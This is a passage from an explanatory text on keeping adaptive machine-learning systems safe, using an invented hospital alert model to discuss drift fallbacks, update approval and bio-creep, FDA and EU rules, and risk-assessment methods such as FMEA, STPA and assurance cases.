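*Narrowing the permitted use* might mean switching off the alert for complex patients and keeping it for routine ones, where it is wrong only 2% of the time. This requires labels for each group to show where the errors are. If the alarm is false, half the regional unit's patients lose a working alert, and nurses have to check them by hand.

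The last option is to hand over to a simpler *fallback*. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture for vehicles and robots, in which a monitor can switch control from the learned component to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. They also want each component to report when its output is unknown or degraded, so that other components do not rely on it as if it were sound. On the ward, the fallback could be the crude pulse alert, which had a 10.5% error rate in its own test. If the main model's error rate is still 3.8%, switching because of a false alarm causes about 67 extra errors per 1,000 patients. If the model's error rate really is 11%, switching hardly helps, even assuming that the alert's 10.5% holds for the new patients. Hospitals therefore need to validate a fallback for the conditions in which it would take over. In other settings the fallback is to stop,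 and Timans and colleagues give as examples halting a production line and refusing loans by default.

Since the responses have different drawbacks, they can require different amounts of evidence. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms where late detection does much more harm. In the betting test, the hospital could freeze updates when the stake reaches £5 and switch to the fallback when it reaches £20. If there is no failure, the stake has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching £5. At an error rate of 11%, reaching £5 takes about half as many patients as reaching £20. After a switch, the learned model should keep making predictions on new patients in the background, because the hospital needs them to judge whether the model is safe to bring back.

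## Approving updates without gradual decline

An alarm goes off only after a bad version has reached patients. Testing each candidate before release can stop some bad versions earlier. But a maker who tests every update can still end up with a much worse system. If the test allows each update to be slightly worse than the last, the losses add up, and if the maker tests enough bad candidates, one will probably pass by luck.

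### Non-inferiority and bio-creep

If a regulator required proof that every update is better than the version it replaces, it would block useful updates, such as one that lets the alert model work with a new blood-pressure monitor but catches the same patients as before. Drug regulators face a similar problem with new drugs that are safer or easier to take than old ones but no more effective. They often accept a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only that the new drug is not worse by more than a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*.

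Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the measure is sensitivity, here meaning the share of dangerously ill patients whom the model catches. The maker runs both versions on the records of 400 such patients. The current version catches 320 (80%), the candidate catches 316 (79%), and the two disagree about 40 patients. The measured loss is 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The maker can therefore be 95% confident that the true loss is below

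1 + 1.645 × 1.6 ≈ 3.6 points,

and the candidate passes. With only 100 patients and the same proportions, the limit would be 6.2 points and the candidate would fail. Too little data leads to rejection, so the burden of proof is on the maker.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study a rule under which an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every performance measure and better on at least one. Suppose the measures are sensitivity and specificity, each with a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, and updates alternate between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25, and the reverse.

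| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% |

Every update in this chain is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but after 20 of them both measures are 12.5 points lower. This is *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials for the decline that can follow when each new drug has to match only the last one approved. It can happen even if every test result is correct. The decline would take 20 months with monthly updates and about four days on Cursor's five-hour cycle.

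A maker can propose such updates without intending harm. Feng and colleagues mention makers who want a simpler or cheaper model with fewer inputs, who overfit to their training data, or whose training data do not represent future patients. They also note that drug companies have changed products for financial reasons, such as to extend a patent or make comparison harder for competitors.

### Choosing the version to compare with

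The simplest remedy is to compare each candidate with the first version instead of the latest. The second update in the example would then fail because it is worse than the original on both measures. But if the system has improved greatly since its release, this policy would allow an update that loses most of that improvement.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, under a shared error budget. The tests run from the oldest approved version to the newest and stop at the first failure. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass every comparison, including at least one it should fail, so adding comparisons does not increase its chance of approval.

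The budget limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 rounds. Spreading that limit evenly over the window gives each bad candidate just over a 1% chance of approval, compared with 5% in an ordinary test. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If the window never ended, the budget would run out and the policy would stop approving anything.

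A variant adds to the budget whenever a version is shown to be better than the last proven improvement. Approval alone adds nothing, because a maker could otherwise increase the budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

The researchers simulated 50 runs of each policy in several situations. The table gives sensitivity for three of these situations. In the first, the candidates declined in the same steps as in the example. In the second, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between worsening and improving. In the third, the maker refitted one model on a growing set of data.

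| Policy | Declining candidates: final | Alternating candidates: final | Growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with all approved versions, shared budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |

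When the candidates declined, comparing them with the latest version led to about nine approved updates in 200 rounds, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. The system moved down the chain more slowly than in the example, probably because each candidate's gain of 1.25 points also had to be proven, which takes a lot of data. When the candidates alternated, comparing them with the first version worked badly. That version was so weak that almost any candidate could beat it, so about 42 updates were approved, both good and bad.

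The shared budget was within about two points of the best testing policy in all three situations. Its main drawback is delay. With growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but the cautious ones reached it later, and more ill patients went undetected in the meantime. A maker who was sure that its updates were improvements would do better to approve them all.

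### When the patients change

The budget's guarantee assumes a constant population, which an adaptive system is unlikely to have. Feng and colleagues tested the policy without that assumption, making every candidate worse than the current version on average but letting performance rise and fall over time. The policy still made almost no bad approvals when the versions' performance rose and fell together, but when it rose and fell at different times, a bad candidate could look better for a while and win approval. Average sensitivity over the run was then about 69%, compared with about 71% for keeping the first version. This might happen in a hospital if the maker used the influenza season to test a version that was good with influenza patients and poor with everyone else.

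The researchers therefore recommend checking that the ranking of versions is stable before using the policy. They also suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between, because no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for approving updates when the population changes over time. The method runs many approval policies side by side, from cautious to optimistic, and gives each a weight that shrinks exponentially as its total loss grows. For example, with a learning rate of 1, after 50 rounds a policy that loses 0.06 per round will have about seven times the weight of one that loses 0.10. The system in use blends the versions that these policies select.

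The weights alone would identify only the best policy, and even that one could be bad. The system can therefore also abstain, at a fixed loss, and leave the patient to a doctor. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.02. The method then keeps the average loss at or below 0.12, whatever updates the maker proposes. In simulations and on real data, the method learned to abstain when performance often dropped and to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

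The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a system that always abstained would also satisfy it. It also depends on a known limit on how much the population can change between rounds, and opening the regional unit might well exceed that limit. The method needs correct outcomes for a representative sample of patients in each round, and a hospital may get these too late. The burden of abstaining is also unlikely to stay fixed on a busy ward, where checking an extra patient takes a nurse away from another.

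### Testing many candidates

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A five-hour cycle produces about 33 candidates a week. If all of them are too poor to deserve approval and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95³³ ≈ 82%.

On average, 1.65 bad candidates would pass. Real candidates share most of their training data, so they are not independent. This makes it less likely that at least one bad candidate passes and more likely that several pass together, but the average stays at 1.65.

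The maker could reduce the chance of any bad approval in a week to 5% by allowing each candidate only a 0.05/33, or about 0.15%, chance of being wrongly approved. Tests this strict need about 2.3 times as many labelled cases to keep the same chance of approving a good update. Five hours of hospital admissions would supply far too few.

Makers are therefore tempted to reuse one set of test patients. Suppose a maker has 33 versions of the alert model, which all have a true error rate of 3.8% but make their mistakes on different patients. It tests them all on the same 1,000 patients and keeps the version with the fewest errors. The standard error of each result is 0.6 percentage points, and the best of 33 results is typically about two standard errors better than average. The chosen version will appear to have an error rate of about 2.5%, but its rate on new patients will still be 3.8%.

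Reusing the test data does more damage when the maker learns from each result. If version 12 fails and version 13 passes, the maker will build version 14 from version 13, and version 14 will inherit some adaptations to the peculiarities of those 1,000 patients. This can happen even if nobody on the development team sees a test record, because the scores contain information about the records.

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear amount, so that entrants learn less from each attempt. Feng and colleagues note that such methods cannot evaluate an update that adds a new kind of input. If the next alert model uses a blood test the hospital has just introduced, the old test data will not include its results. Feng and colleagues' own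 policies avoid reusing test data by testing each candidate only on data collected after the maker proposed it.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Fresh data are expensive, so makers also want to keep using what they learned about earlier versions. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (Li and Chen, 2026) uses a counterexample to a published theorem to show how this can go wrong. The counterexample works like the betting test for monitoring errors, in which a large stake counts as evidence.

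Suppose 256 gamblers each bet £1 on a different number, and one number comes up at random. The winner ends up with £255.75 and each of the others with a tenth of a penny, so every bet was fair. A statistician then looks at the result, switches to the winner's bet and counts the £255.75 as if that bet had been chosen from the start. The theorem allows one such switch and sets the threshold for a 5% error rate at £120. The winner always passes £120, so the false-alarm rate is 100%. With enough gamblers, the same would happen at any fixed threshold.

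The statistician can correct this by dividing the chosen gambler's later stake by its value at the time of the switch. The evidence then starts again from £1, and only later winnings count. A maker who picks the most promising version after looking at the data, and then cites that version's whole record in its favour, makes the same mistake as a statistician who skips this correction.

Li and Chen also propose recording each result with the experiment that produced it and the assumptions that link it to the present claim. For example, a test of May's alert model remains evidence about that model, but it counts as evidence about June's model only under a further assumption, such as that the two models give the same answers for routine patients. If that assumption turns out to be false, the hospital must discard the conclusions that relied on it, but it can keep any results from testing June's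 model directly. If the remaining evidence is not enough to determine whether the model meets its limit, the question stays open until someone collects more.

This prevents a hospital from relying on lapsed evidence or discarding evidence that is still good. But the method's error guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true, and the chance that they are false may be unknown.

### The FDA's change control plans

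Under US medical device law, the FDA has traditionally evaluated a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that changes generally required a further submission to the FDA until Congress authorised an alternative in 2022. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The FDA reissued this final guidance in August 2025.

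A plan has three parts. For the alert model, they might look like this:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The maker will refit the model every month on recent records from the same hospitals, and every hospital will get the same version.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, such as a loss of no more than 2 points in sensitivity.
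3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the reissued guidance lets a maker document a change internally, without a new submission, if the change is on the list and the maker follows the protocol exactly. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic, continuous or site-specific updates, and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go.

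To address bio-creep, the FDA wants makers to follow its guidance and test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. In the example of alternating losses, the comparison with the original would stop the decline early, but it would not protect later improvements. If the alert model's sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% over several updates, a series of slightly worse updates could bring it back to 80% without failing either comparison. The policy of comparing each update with every approved version would prevent this.

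A similar safeguard applies between manufacturers. Most makers of AI devices enter the US market by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must show equivalence to the version from before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, other makers can compare their devices with that version, so some drift is still possible.

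The FDA asks makers who intend to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it, but does not limit the number of uses. A maker may also retest a candidate that failed for a reason unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a server has crashed, but if makers find such reasons too easily, bad candidates will get second attempts, and one with a 5% chance of passing a single test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

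At least one company has used a plan for a retrained model, in this case Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity requirements set for the original and be non-inferior to the previous version in patient subgroups. The program stays locked between updates.

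*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of 794 AI-enabled devices, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents included all four elements the researchers looked for in 72% of cases. Plans are optional, and the FDA issued its first final guidance on them only in December 2024, so the low uptake partly reflects how new they are.

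Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that 22 of the 34 radiology AI devices with such plans were cleared in 2025. The devices' public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or specify how much drift would trigger retraining, though the confidential plans may cover both. Without that information, a hospital choosing between two devices cannot tell which maker would notice a decline in performance sooner.

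The FDA had issued 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, but there seems to be no published count of the devices that keep learning in use. That number is probably very small. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported any update with new data. Most of the evidence on bio-creep in medical software comes from simulations, because few real devices have been updated enough times to show it.

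### EU rules on learning after sale

The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The maker needs a new assessment after any *substantial modification*, which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the maker defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The exemption resembles an FDA plan, but the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give. "Monthly retraining on new patient records" might be enough, or the maker might have to state limits on how much performance can change.

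If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, Article 15 of the Act also requires its maker to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This requirement covers a self-fulfilling feedback loop well. It less clearly covers a self-negating loop, because an alert that prevents an illness was not biased, even though it looks wrong in the record.

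These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products, including medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

Until then, medical software in Europe is subject mainly to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the regulation has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after release. Any significant change to the algorithm requires a new assessment, which may lead makers to freeze their models. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of the 35 bodies that carry out these assessments offered an audit within a year. A hospital might spend that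 year using a model that its maker already knows how to improve.

### What the rules leave unmeasured

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Version to compare with | The original and the latest | Not specified |
| Largest acceptable loss | The maker proposes it and the FDA reviews it | No figure |
| Limit on the number of candidates tested | None | None |
| Total error allowed across all updates | None | None |

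The US rules are more specific about bio-creep because they name the versions to compare. The EU Act includes a duty on feedback loops but does not state how to measure a loop or how weak it must be. Neither system requires an error budget across updates, so a maker could run every test correctly and still be likely to approve a bad version within a year.

González and colleagues add that neither set of rules defines better or worse performance. For example, the alert model's June update helped routine patients and harmed complex ones without changing the overall error rate in the original test. The FDA expects makers to examine high-risk subgroups and to check that a gain in one area does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, but the maker proposes what counts as unacceptable. González and colleagues want makers to settle that definition before approval, including how they will weigh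 a gain for some patients against a loss for others.

Makers could also publish two figures that the rules do not require. The first is the difference in performance between the best earlier version and the current one on the same recent patients, which would reveal a decline that comparisons with the original and the latest version can miss. The second is the number of candidates they tested, including those that failed. The evidence for a version is much stronger if it passed as the only candidate of the month than if it passed after 32 others had failed.

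## Assessing the risks and judging which are the largest

A full record of tested candidates helps a hospital judge one update, but the hospital must also decide which dangers deserve most of its staff's time. Engineers have ranked dangers in aircraft, power stations and radiotherapy clinics for decades, and several groups have tried the same methods on systems with learned components. The methods work well for finding ways a system can go wrong, but showing which risk is largest is much harder because it requires probabilities that nobody has measured.

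### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the steps of a process and the ways each step can fail. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) adapts a radiotherapy version of FMEA to a hospital imaging service. On its scales, an occurrence rating of 1 means a failure happens in under 0.01% of cases, and 10 means over 5%. A detection rating of 1 means under 0.01% of failures go unnoticed, and 10 means over 20%.

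Suppose a team at the invented hospital rates two of the alert model's failures.

| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation mismatch | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |
| Misleading explanation | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |

The team would address explanations first. But if it gave mismatch one more point for detection, the product would be 4 × 8 × 8 = 256, and mismatch would rank above explanations. The extra point is easy to justify, because staff are less likely to suspect that the patients have changed when every alert comes with a plausible reason. A team that considers the two failures together could therefore rank them in the opposite order from a team that fills in each row separately.

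Small disagreements between raters have a similar effect. If every rating could be off by one point either way, the product for mismatch could range from 126 to 360, and the product for explanations from 140 to 378.

Multiplication also treats the ratings as amounts, when they are only positions on a scale. The top of the occurrence scale stands for a frequency at least 500 times that of the bottom. If each step up the scale multiplies the frequency by the same factor, that factor is about two. Misleading explanations, rated two points higher for occurrence, would then be about four times as common as mismatch, but their higher rating increases the product by a factor of only 1.5. Whether mismatch is still the larger risk depends on how much extra harm its three additional points of severity represent, which the scale does not define.

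Very different risks can also get the same score, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. In the imaging example, lack of robustness scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the same as misleading explanations above, although it is rarer, more severe and harder to detect.

Mercolli and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to multiply the ratings. They describe their numbers as illustrative and point out that reliable data on failure rates are often missing. The products can still sort the risks roughly. A hardware fault in their example scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, and no plausible disagreement about the ratings would raise it to 240. But the products are too imprecise to rank a risk that scores 240 above one that scores 224.

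The group combines FMEA with a *fault tree*, which starts from the harm and works back through its causes. An "and" gate joins two causes that must coincide. In the imaging service, a wrong output harms a patient only if the doctors also miss it. The group therefore argues that a clinic can safely use even an unreliable model if its doctors catch the errors, though it recommends more than one safeguard.

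How much protection an "and" gate gives depends on whether the causes are independent. Suppose the alert model misses 20% of dangerously ill patients and nurses, checking for themselves, overlook 10%. If the two are independent, 2% of dangerously ill patients are missed by both. If nurses relax when there is no alert and overlook half of the patients the model missed, the figure is 10%. The second case is more realistic for a model that people trust. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, for instance, clinicians gave little protection against a biased model's errors.

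### System-theoretic process analysis

Harm can also occur when every part of a system does what its designers intended. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find such cases. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out its four steps, which would run as follows for the alert model:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a death from untreated illness.
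2. Draw the control structure. The maker updates the model, the model alerts the nurses, and the nurses treat the patients. Patients' records carry feedback to the nurses and the maker.
3. Go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

For the third step, analysts use four standard types of unsafe action, which Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) list in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Each type applies to the maker's updates as well as the model's alerts.

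| Type of unsafe action | Alert to a nurse | Monthly update |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No alert for an ill patient | No update after a guideline changes |
| Harmful when given | A false alarm draws a nurse away from an ill patient | The new version is worse for complex patients |
| Badly timed | The alert comes after treatment has begun | The release comes before the test outcomes |
| Wrong duration | The alert clears after one normal reading | A freeze on updates outlasts the problem |

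The update that is worse for complex patients might be released because the hospital investigates only patients with an alert, so the maker measures too low an error rate. In that case, the model, the record system and the maker's test all work as designed, and the fault is that no feedback comes from patients without alerts. A team that checked each component for a defect could easily miss this. The remedy is again to review randomly chosen patients.

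STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot rank the dangers it finds. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about STPA and FMEA. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure the assessment of social and ethical risks, but that the industry's fast pace makes them hard to adopt. A workshop that takes several days can fit between monthly updates but not into Cursor's five-hour cycle. A company that updates so often would have to analyse the update rule once and then check that each release stays within what that analysis covered.

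Standard STPA has a further gap when a component learns. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied the method to systems with learned components, and only two modelled development as well as operation. All 31 treated the learned component as a single box, but the root cause of a bad output may lie in the training data or in a choice someone made months earlier.

DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding the stages of development, from preparing data to evaluation, and the layers of the model to the control structure. The test case is an automatic emergency brake whose model learns by trial and error in simulation. Ordinary STPA identifies the unsafe action "the component does not send the correct signal". DeepSTPA traces this back to possible causes, such as a developer leaving a secondary goal out of the reward or an image-processing layer whose settings discard too much detail.

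The group rates its method as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial", but rates its own method as slower and more difficult. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the group made the comparison itself and a longer list of hazards does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. An ordinary accuracy test would often reveal a badly chosen layer anyway.

The development stages are the more valuable addition for an adaptive system because its development never ends. For example, someone analyzing Cursor's released model would have found the invalid tool calls but not the earlier decision about training data that caused them.

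### Estimating the failure rate from tests

Tests can supply the probabilities that both methods lack, at least for some failures. If a system fails with probability p in each case, its chance of passing n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is 5%, p is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, a maker can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure in the 3,000 cases would raise this limit to about 0.16%.

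The test cases must be representative of use. Engineers describe use with an *operational profile*, which states how often each kind of case occurs, and draw the test cases to match it. If some kinds of case turn out to be up to five times as common in use as in the test, the limit rises by the same factor, from 0.1% to 0.5%, under the reweighting bound explained earlier. Bringing the limit back to 0.1% would take 15,000 failure-free cases from the old profile or 3,000 from the new one.

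A maker that expects the profile to change can test 1,500 routine and 1,500 complex patients. Neither group can then be more than twice as common in use as in the test, so the limit is 0.2% for any mix of the two.

A low failure rate per patient can hide a serious weakness if the dangerous situation is rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is about to have a cardiac arrest, and the model fails if it gives no alert for such a patient. A representative test of 3,000 patients would include about three of them. Even if the model caught all three, it might miss as many as 63% of such patients in use.

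Safety engineers therefore often set targets for the *probability of failure on demand*, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. To show that this probability is below 0.1%, the maker would need to test the model on 3,000 patients who were about to have a cardiac arrest. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would take 250 years to see that many. Pooling records from many hospitals would shorten the wait, but the hospitals' operational profiles may differ.

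When failures occur in testing, a Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the system meets its target. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies this calculation to simulated landings. It starts by treating every true success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s safe landings and f unsafe ones, the probability distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The method approves a controller once the probability that its true success rate is 95% or more reaches 95%, rejects it if that probability falls to 5%, and otherwise continues testing up to 100 landings.

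One controller had a success rate of 95.7% in testing, just above the 95% target. It would have passed a simple comparison with the target, but the probability that its true success rate met the target was only 0.57, so testing had to continue. Another controller succeeded 99% of the time. Its probability of meeting the target was 0.96, so it was approved. With no failures, 58 landings would be enough for approval.

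The result depends on the starting assumption and on the simulated conditions. Jiang and Yang also have not checked how often their rule approves a bad controller when someone looks at the result after every landing. Their probabilities apply only to frozen versions of a controller, and further training may make it worse. They saved a copy of one controller after every million training steps, and its success rate was 94.1% after seven million steps, 87.2% after eight million and 95.7% after ten million. With about 100 landings per version, chance may account for some of the variation. Still, anyone who assumed that more training could only help might have replaced the seventh version with a worse one.

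Evidence from before an update can still be useful. Suppose May's alert model had no failures of a certain serious kind in 3,000 cases, which puts its rate of such failures below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. June's version gives a different answer for 2% of patients, which the hospital can measure without labels by running both versions on the same records. Where the versions agree, June's fails only if May's does. At the same confidence, June's failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%.

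The hospital can lower this limit by checking outcomes only for patients on whom the versions disagree. If it reviews 60 of them and finds no failure by June's version, the failure rate within that group is probably below 5%. The group is 2% of all patients, so it adds at most 0.1 percentage points, and the overall limit is 0.2%. The hospital reviews 60 patients rather than 3,000, but the confidence falls from 95% to about 90% because two separate estimates now have to be right. This works only while current patients still match those in May's test.

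### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

No single test covers all three failures, so someone has to combine the results and keep track of what each one assumes. An assurance case does this by breaking a claim such as "the alert is safe to use on this ward" into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a way to build the part that deals with learned components:

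1. List the known weaknesses of such components that are relevant to the system.
2. Break each weakness into specific goals.
3. Turn each goal into a requirement that is either met or not met.
4. Apply measurements and remedies during development and use until every requirement is met.

Their example is a driverless regional train with a component that marks the track in camera images. For the concern "lack of robustness", they set three goals. The component must keep working under listed conditions such as fog, sensor noise and dirt on the lens. A search for unlisted conditions must find no further weakness. Experts must agree that deliberate attacks on the images are too unlikely to need testing.

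Inaccurate labels are another concern. One person might mark only the metal rails as "track" while another marks the whole structure, so the method requires written guidelines and human checks on a set share of the labels. It also requires developers to train one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones. If the two copies perform about equally well, labelling errors of that kind matter little.

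The method makes gaps visible because each concern needs at least one requirement and each requirement needs evidence. But the example leaves most numerical thresholds open, and a requirement with a lenient threshold is easy to meet. Nobody can prove that the list of conditions is complete. Schnitzer and colleagues also state that dealing with every concern would not give an estimate of the probability of harm. The assurance case needs figures such as the failure rates above to estimate that probability.

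For an adaptive system, the recorded assumptions may be the most useful part. Like Li and Chen's records, they show which evidence a change has undermined. Part of the case for the alert model might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence | Assumption | Needs review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at most 5% of patients | 3.8% wrong in a test of 1,000 | 10% of patients are complex | The regional unit opens, or the model changes |
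| Works if the wristbands fail | A test with them switched off | The bedside monitors still work | The model gains a new input |
| Nurses notice most missed patients | A study on the ward | Staffing stays the same | Rotas or the alert screen change |
| Staff detect a rise in errors within 40 days | A trial of the monitoring system | Outcomes arrive within 30 days | Outcomes start to arrive later |

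Each monthly update affects the first row, and may affect the second if retraining makes the model rely less on the monitor and more on the wristband. The regional unit affects the first row and probably the third, because complex patients take more of the nurses' time.

### The dispute over borrowed methods

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have adopted safety techniques without the conditions that make them work. FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where parts wear out at random and engineers know from experience how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same input causes the same failure until someone changes the design. Counting random component failures therefore does little to explain why a learned component goes wrong, and it misses failures that arise when sound components interact. Khlaaf prefers methods that cover the whole system, including STPA, and would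 start any assessment by defining the system's operational domain.

The objection to component-level analysis is sound, but a systematic failure can still have a frequency. Pulse model B, which depends on the wristband, fails whenever a patient with a fast pulse has a wristband with a flat battery. If that happens for one patient in 200, the failure rate is 0.5%. This rate depends on the setting as well as the model, so better batteries would lower it without any change to the model.

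This supports the emphasis on operational domains. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf still measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by its severity, but leaves to later research how to find that probability, which is the hardest number to determine.

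Khlaaf also objects to defining safety as whether a system does what its makers intended. An alert model could meet its specification and still cause harm if its false alarms kept nurses from other patients. On this view, a hospital has to look for harm from intended behaviour as well as from failures.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about estimating probabilities in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used, traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates the likelihood of each step. The paper adapts it to general-purpose AI by asking for broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%", instead of single figures. Assessors must record the evidence and assumptions behind each band.

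The approach could apply to the hospital too. Suppose assessors put the chance that the mix of patients changes sharply within a year at between 10% and 100%. They give the same band to the chance that nobody retests the model in time, and put the chance that the extra errors then cause a death at between 1% and 10%. The probability of such a death within the year is then

between 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01% and 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10%.

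The result spans a factor of 1,000. If the band for a death from a misleading explanation were 0.1% to 1%, the hospital could not rank the two risks. The assessment would still be less misleading than a comparison of 224 with 240, because it shows the uncertainty and where better information would help. A firm opening date for the regional unit would narrow the first band at no cost.

This method is also harder to apply to adaptive systems. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Assessors can widen the bands to allow for unknown failures, but the width is then a matter of judgement. Khlaaf's objection applies to the steps for which assessors have no data. It has much less force where a hospital can measure a step, such as how long its staff take to notice extra errors.

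### What "leading" can mean

Calling the three failures *leading* risks is a claim about their size. The easiest evidence to find is how often people write about them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI and sorts them into 24 subdomains. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorts 383 research papers on AI safety into eight types of risk and ranks the types by number of papers.

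| | Repository of 74 documents | Review of 383 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A risk that a document names | A paper that addresses a risk |
| Weak robustness | A subdomain, shared with lack of capability | 1st of 8, as noise and outliers |
| Misleading explanations | Nearest subdomain is lack of transparency | Part of the 2nd type, lack of monitoring |
| Validation mismatch | No subdomain of its own | Nearest type, changing distributions, is 7th |

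Robustness and explanations look more prominent than mismatch on these counts, but both counts probably understate mismatch because of how the researchers collected their material. The search for papers required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which a paper on robustness would almost always contain but a paper on testing a sepsis model at a second hospital might not. The reviewers also left out papers whose findings applied only to one narrow field, and the repository excluded documents about a single sector. These exclusions matter for mismatch because much of the evidence on it comes from medicine.

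The repository's count also depends on how finely each document divides its subject. A document with 40 subcategories adds more entries than one with five broad headings, even if both cover the same dangers. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, and they call for research on both. They found that 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before. They point out, however, that this division fits poorly with models that developers keep retraining.

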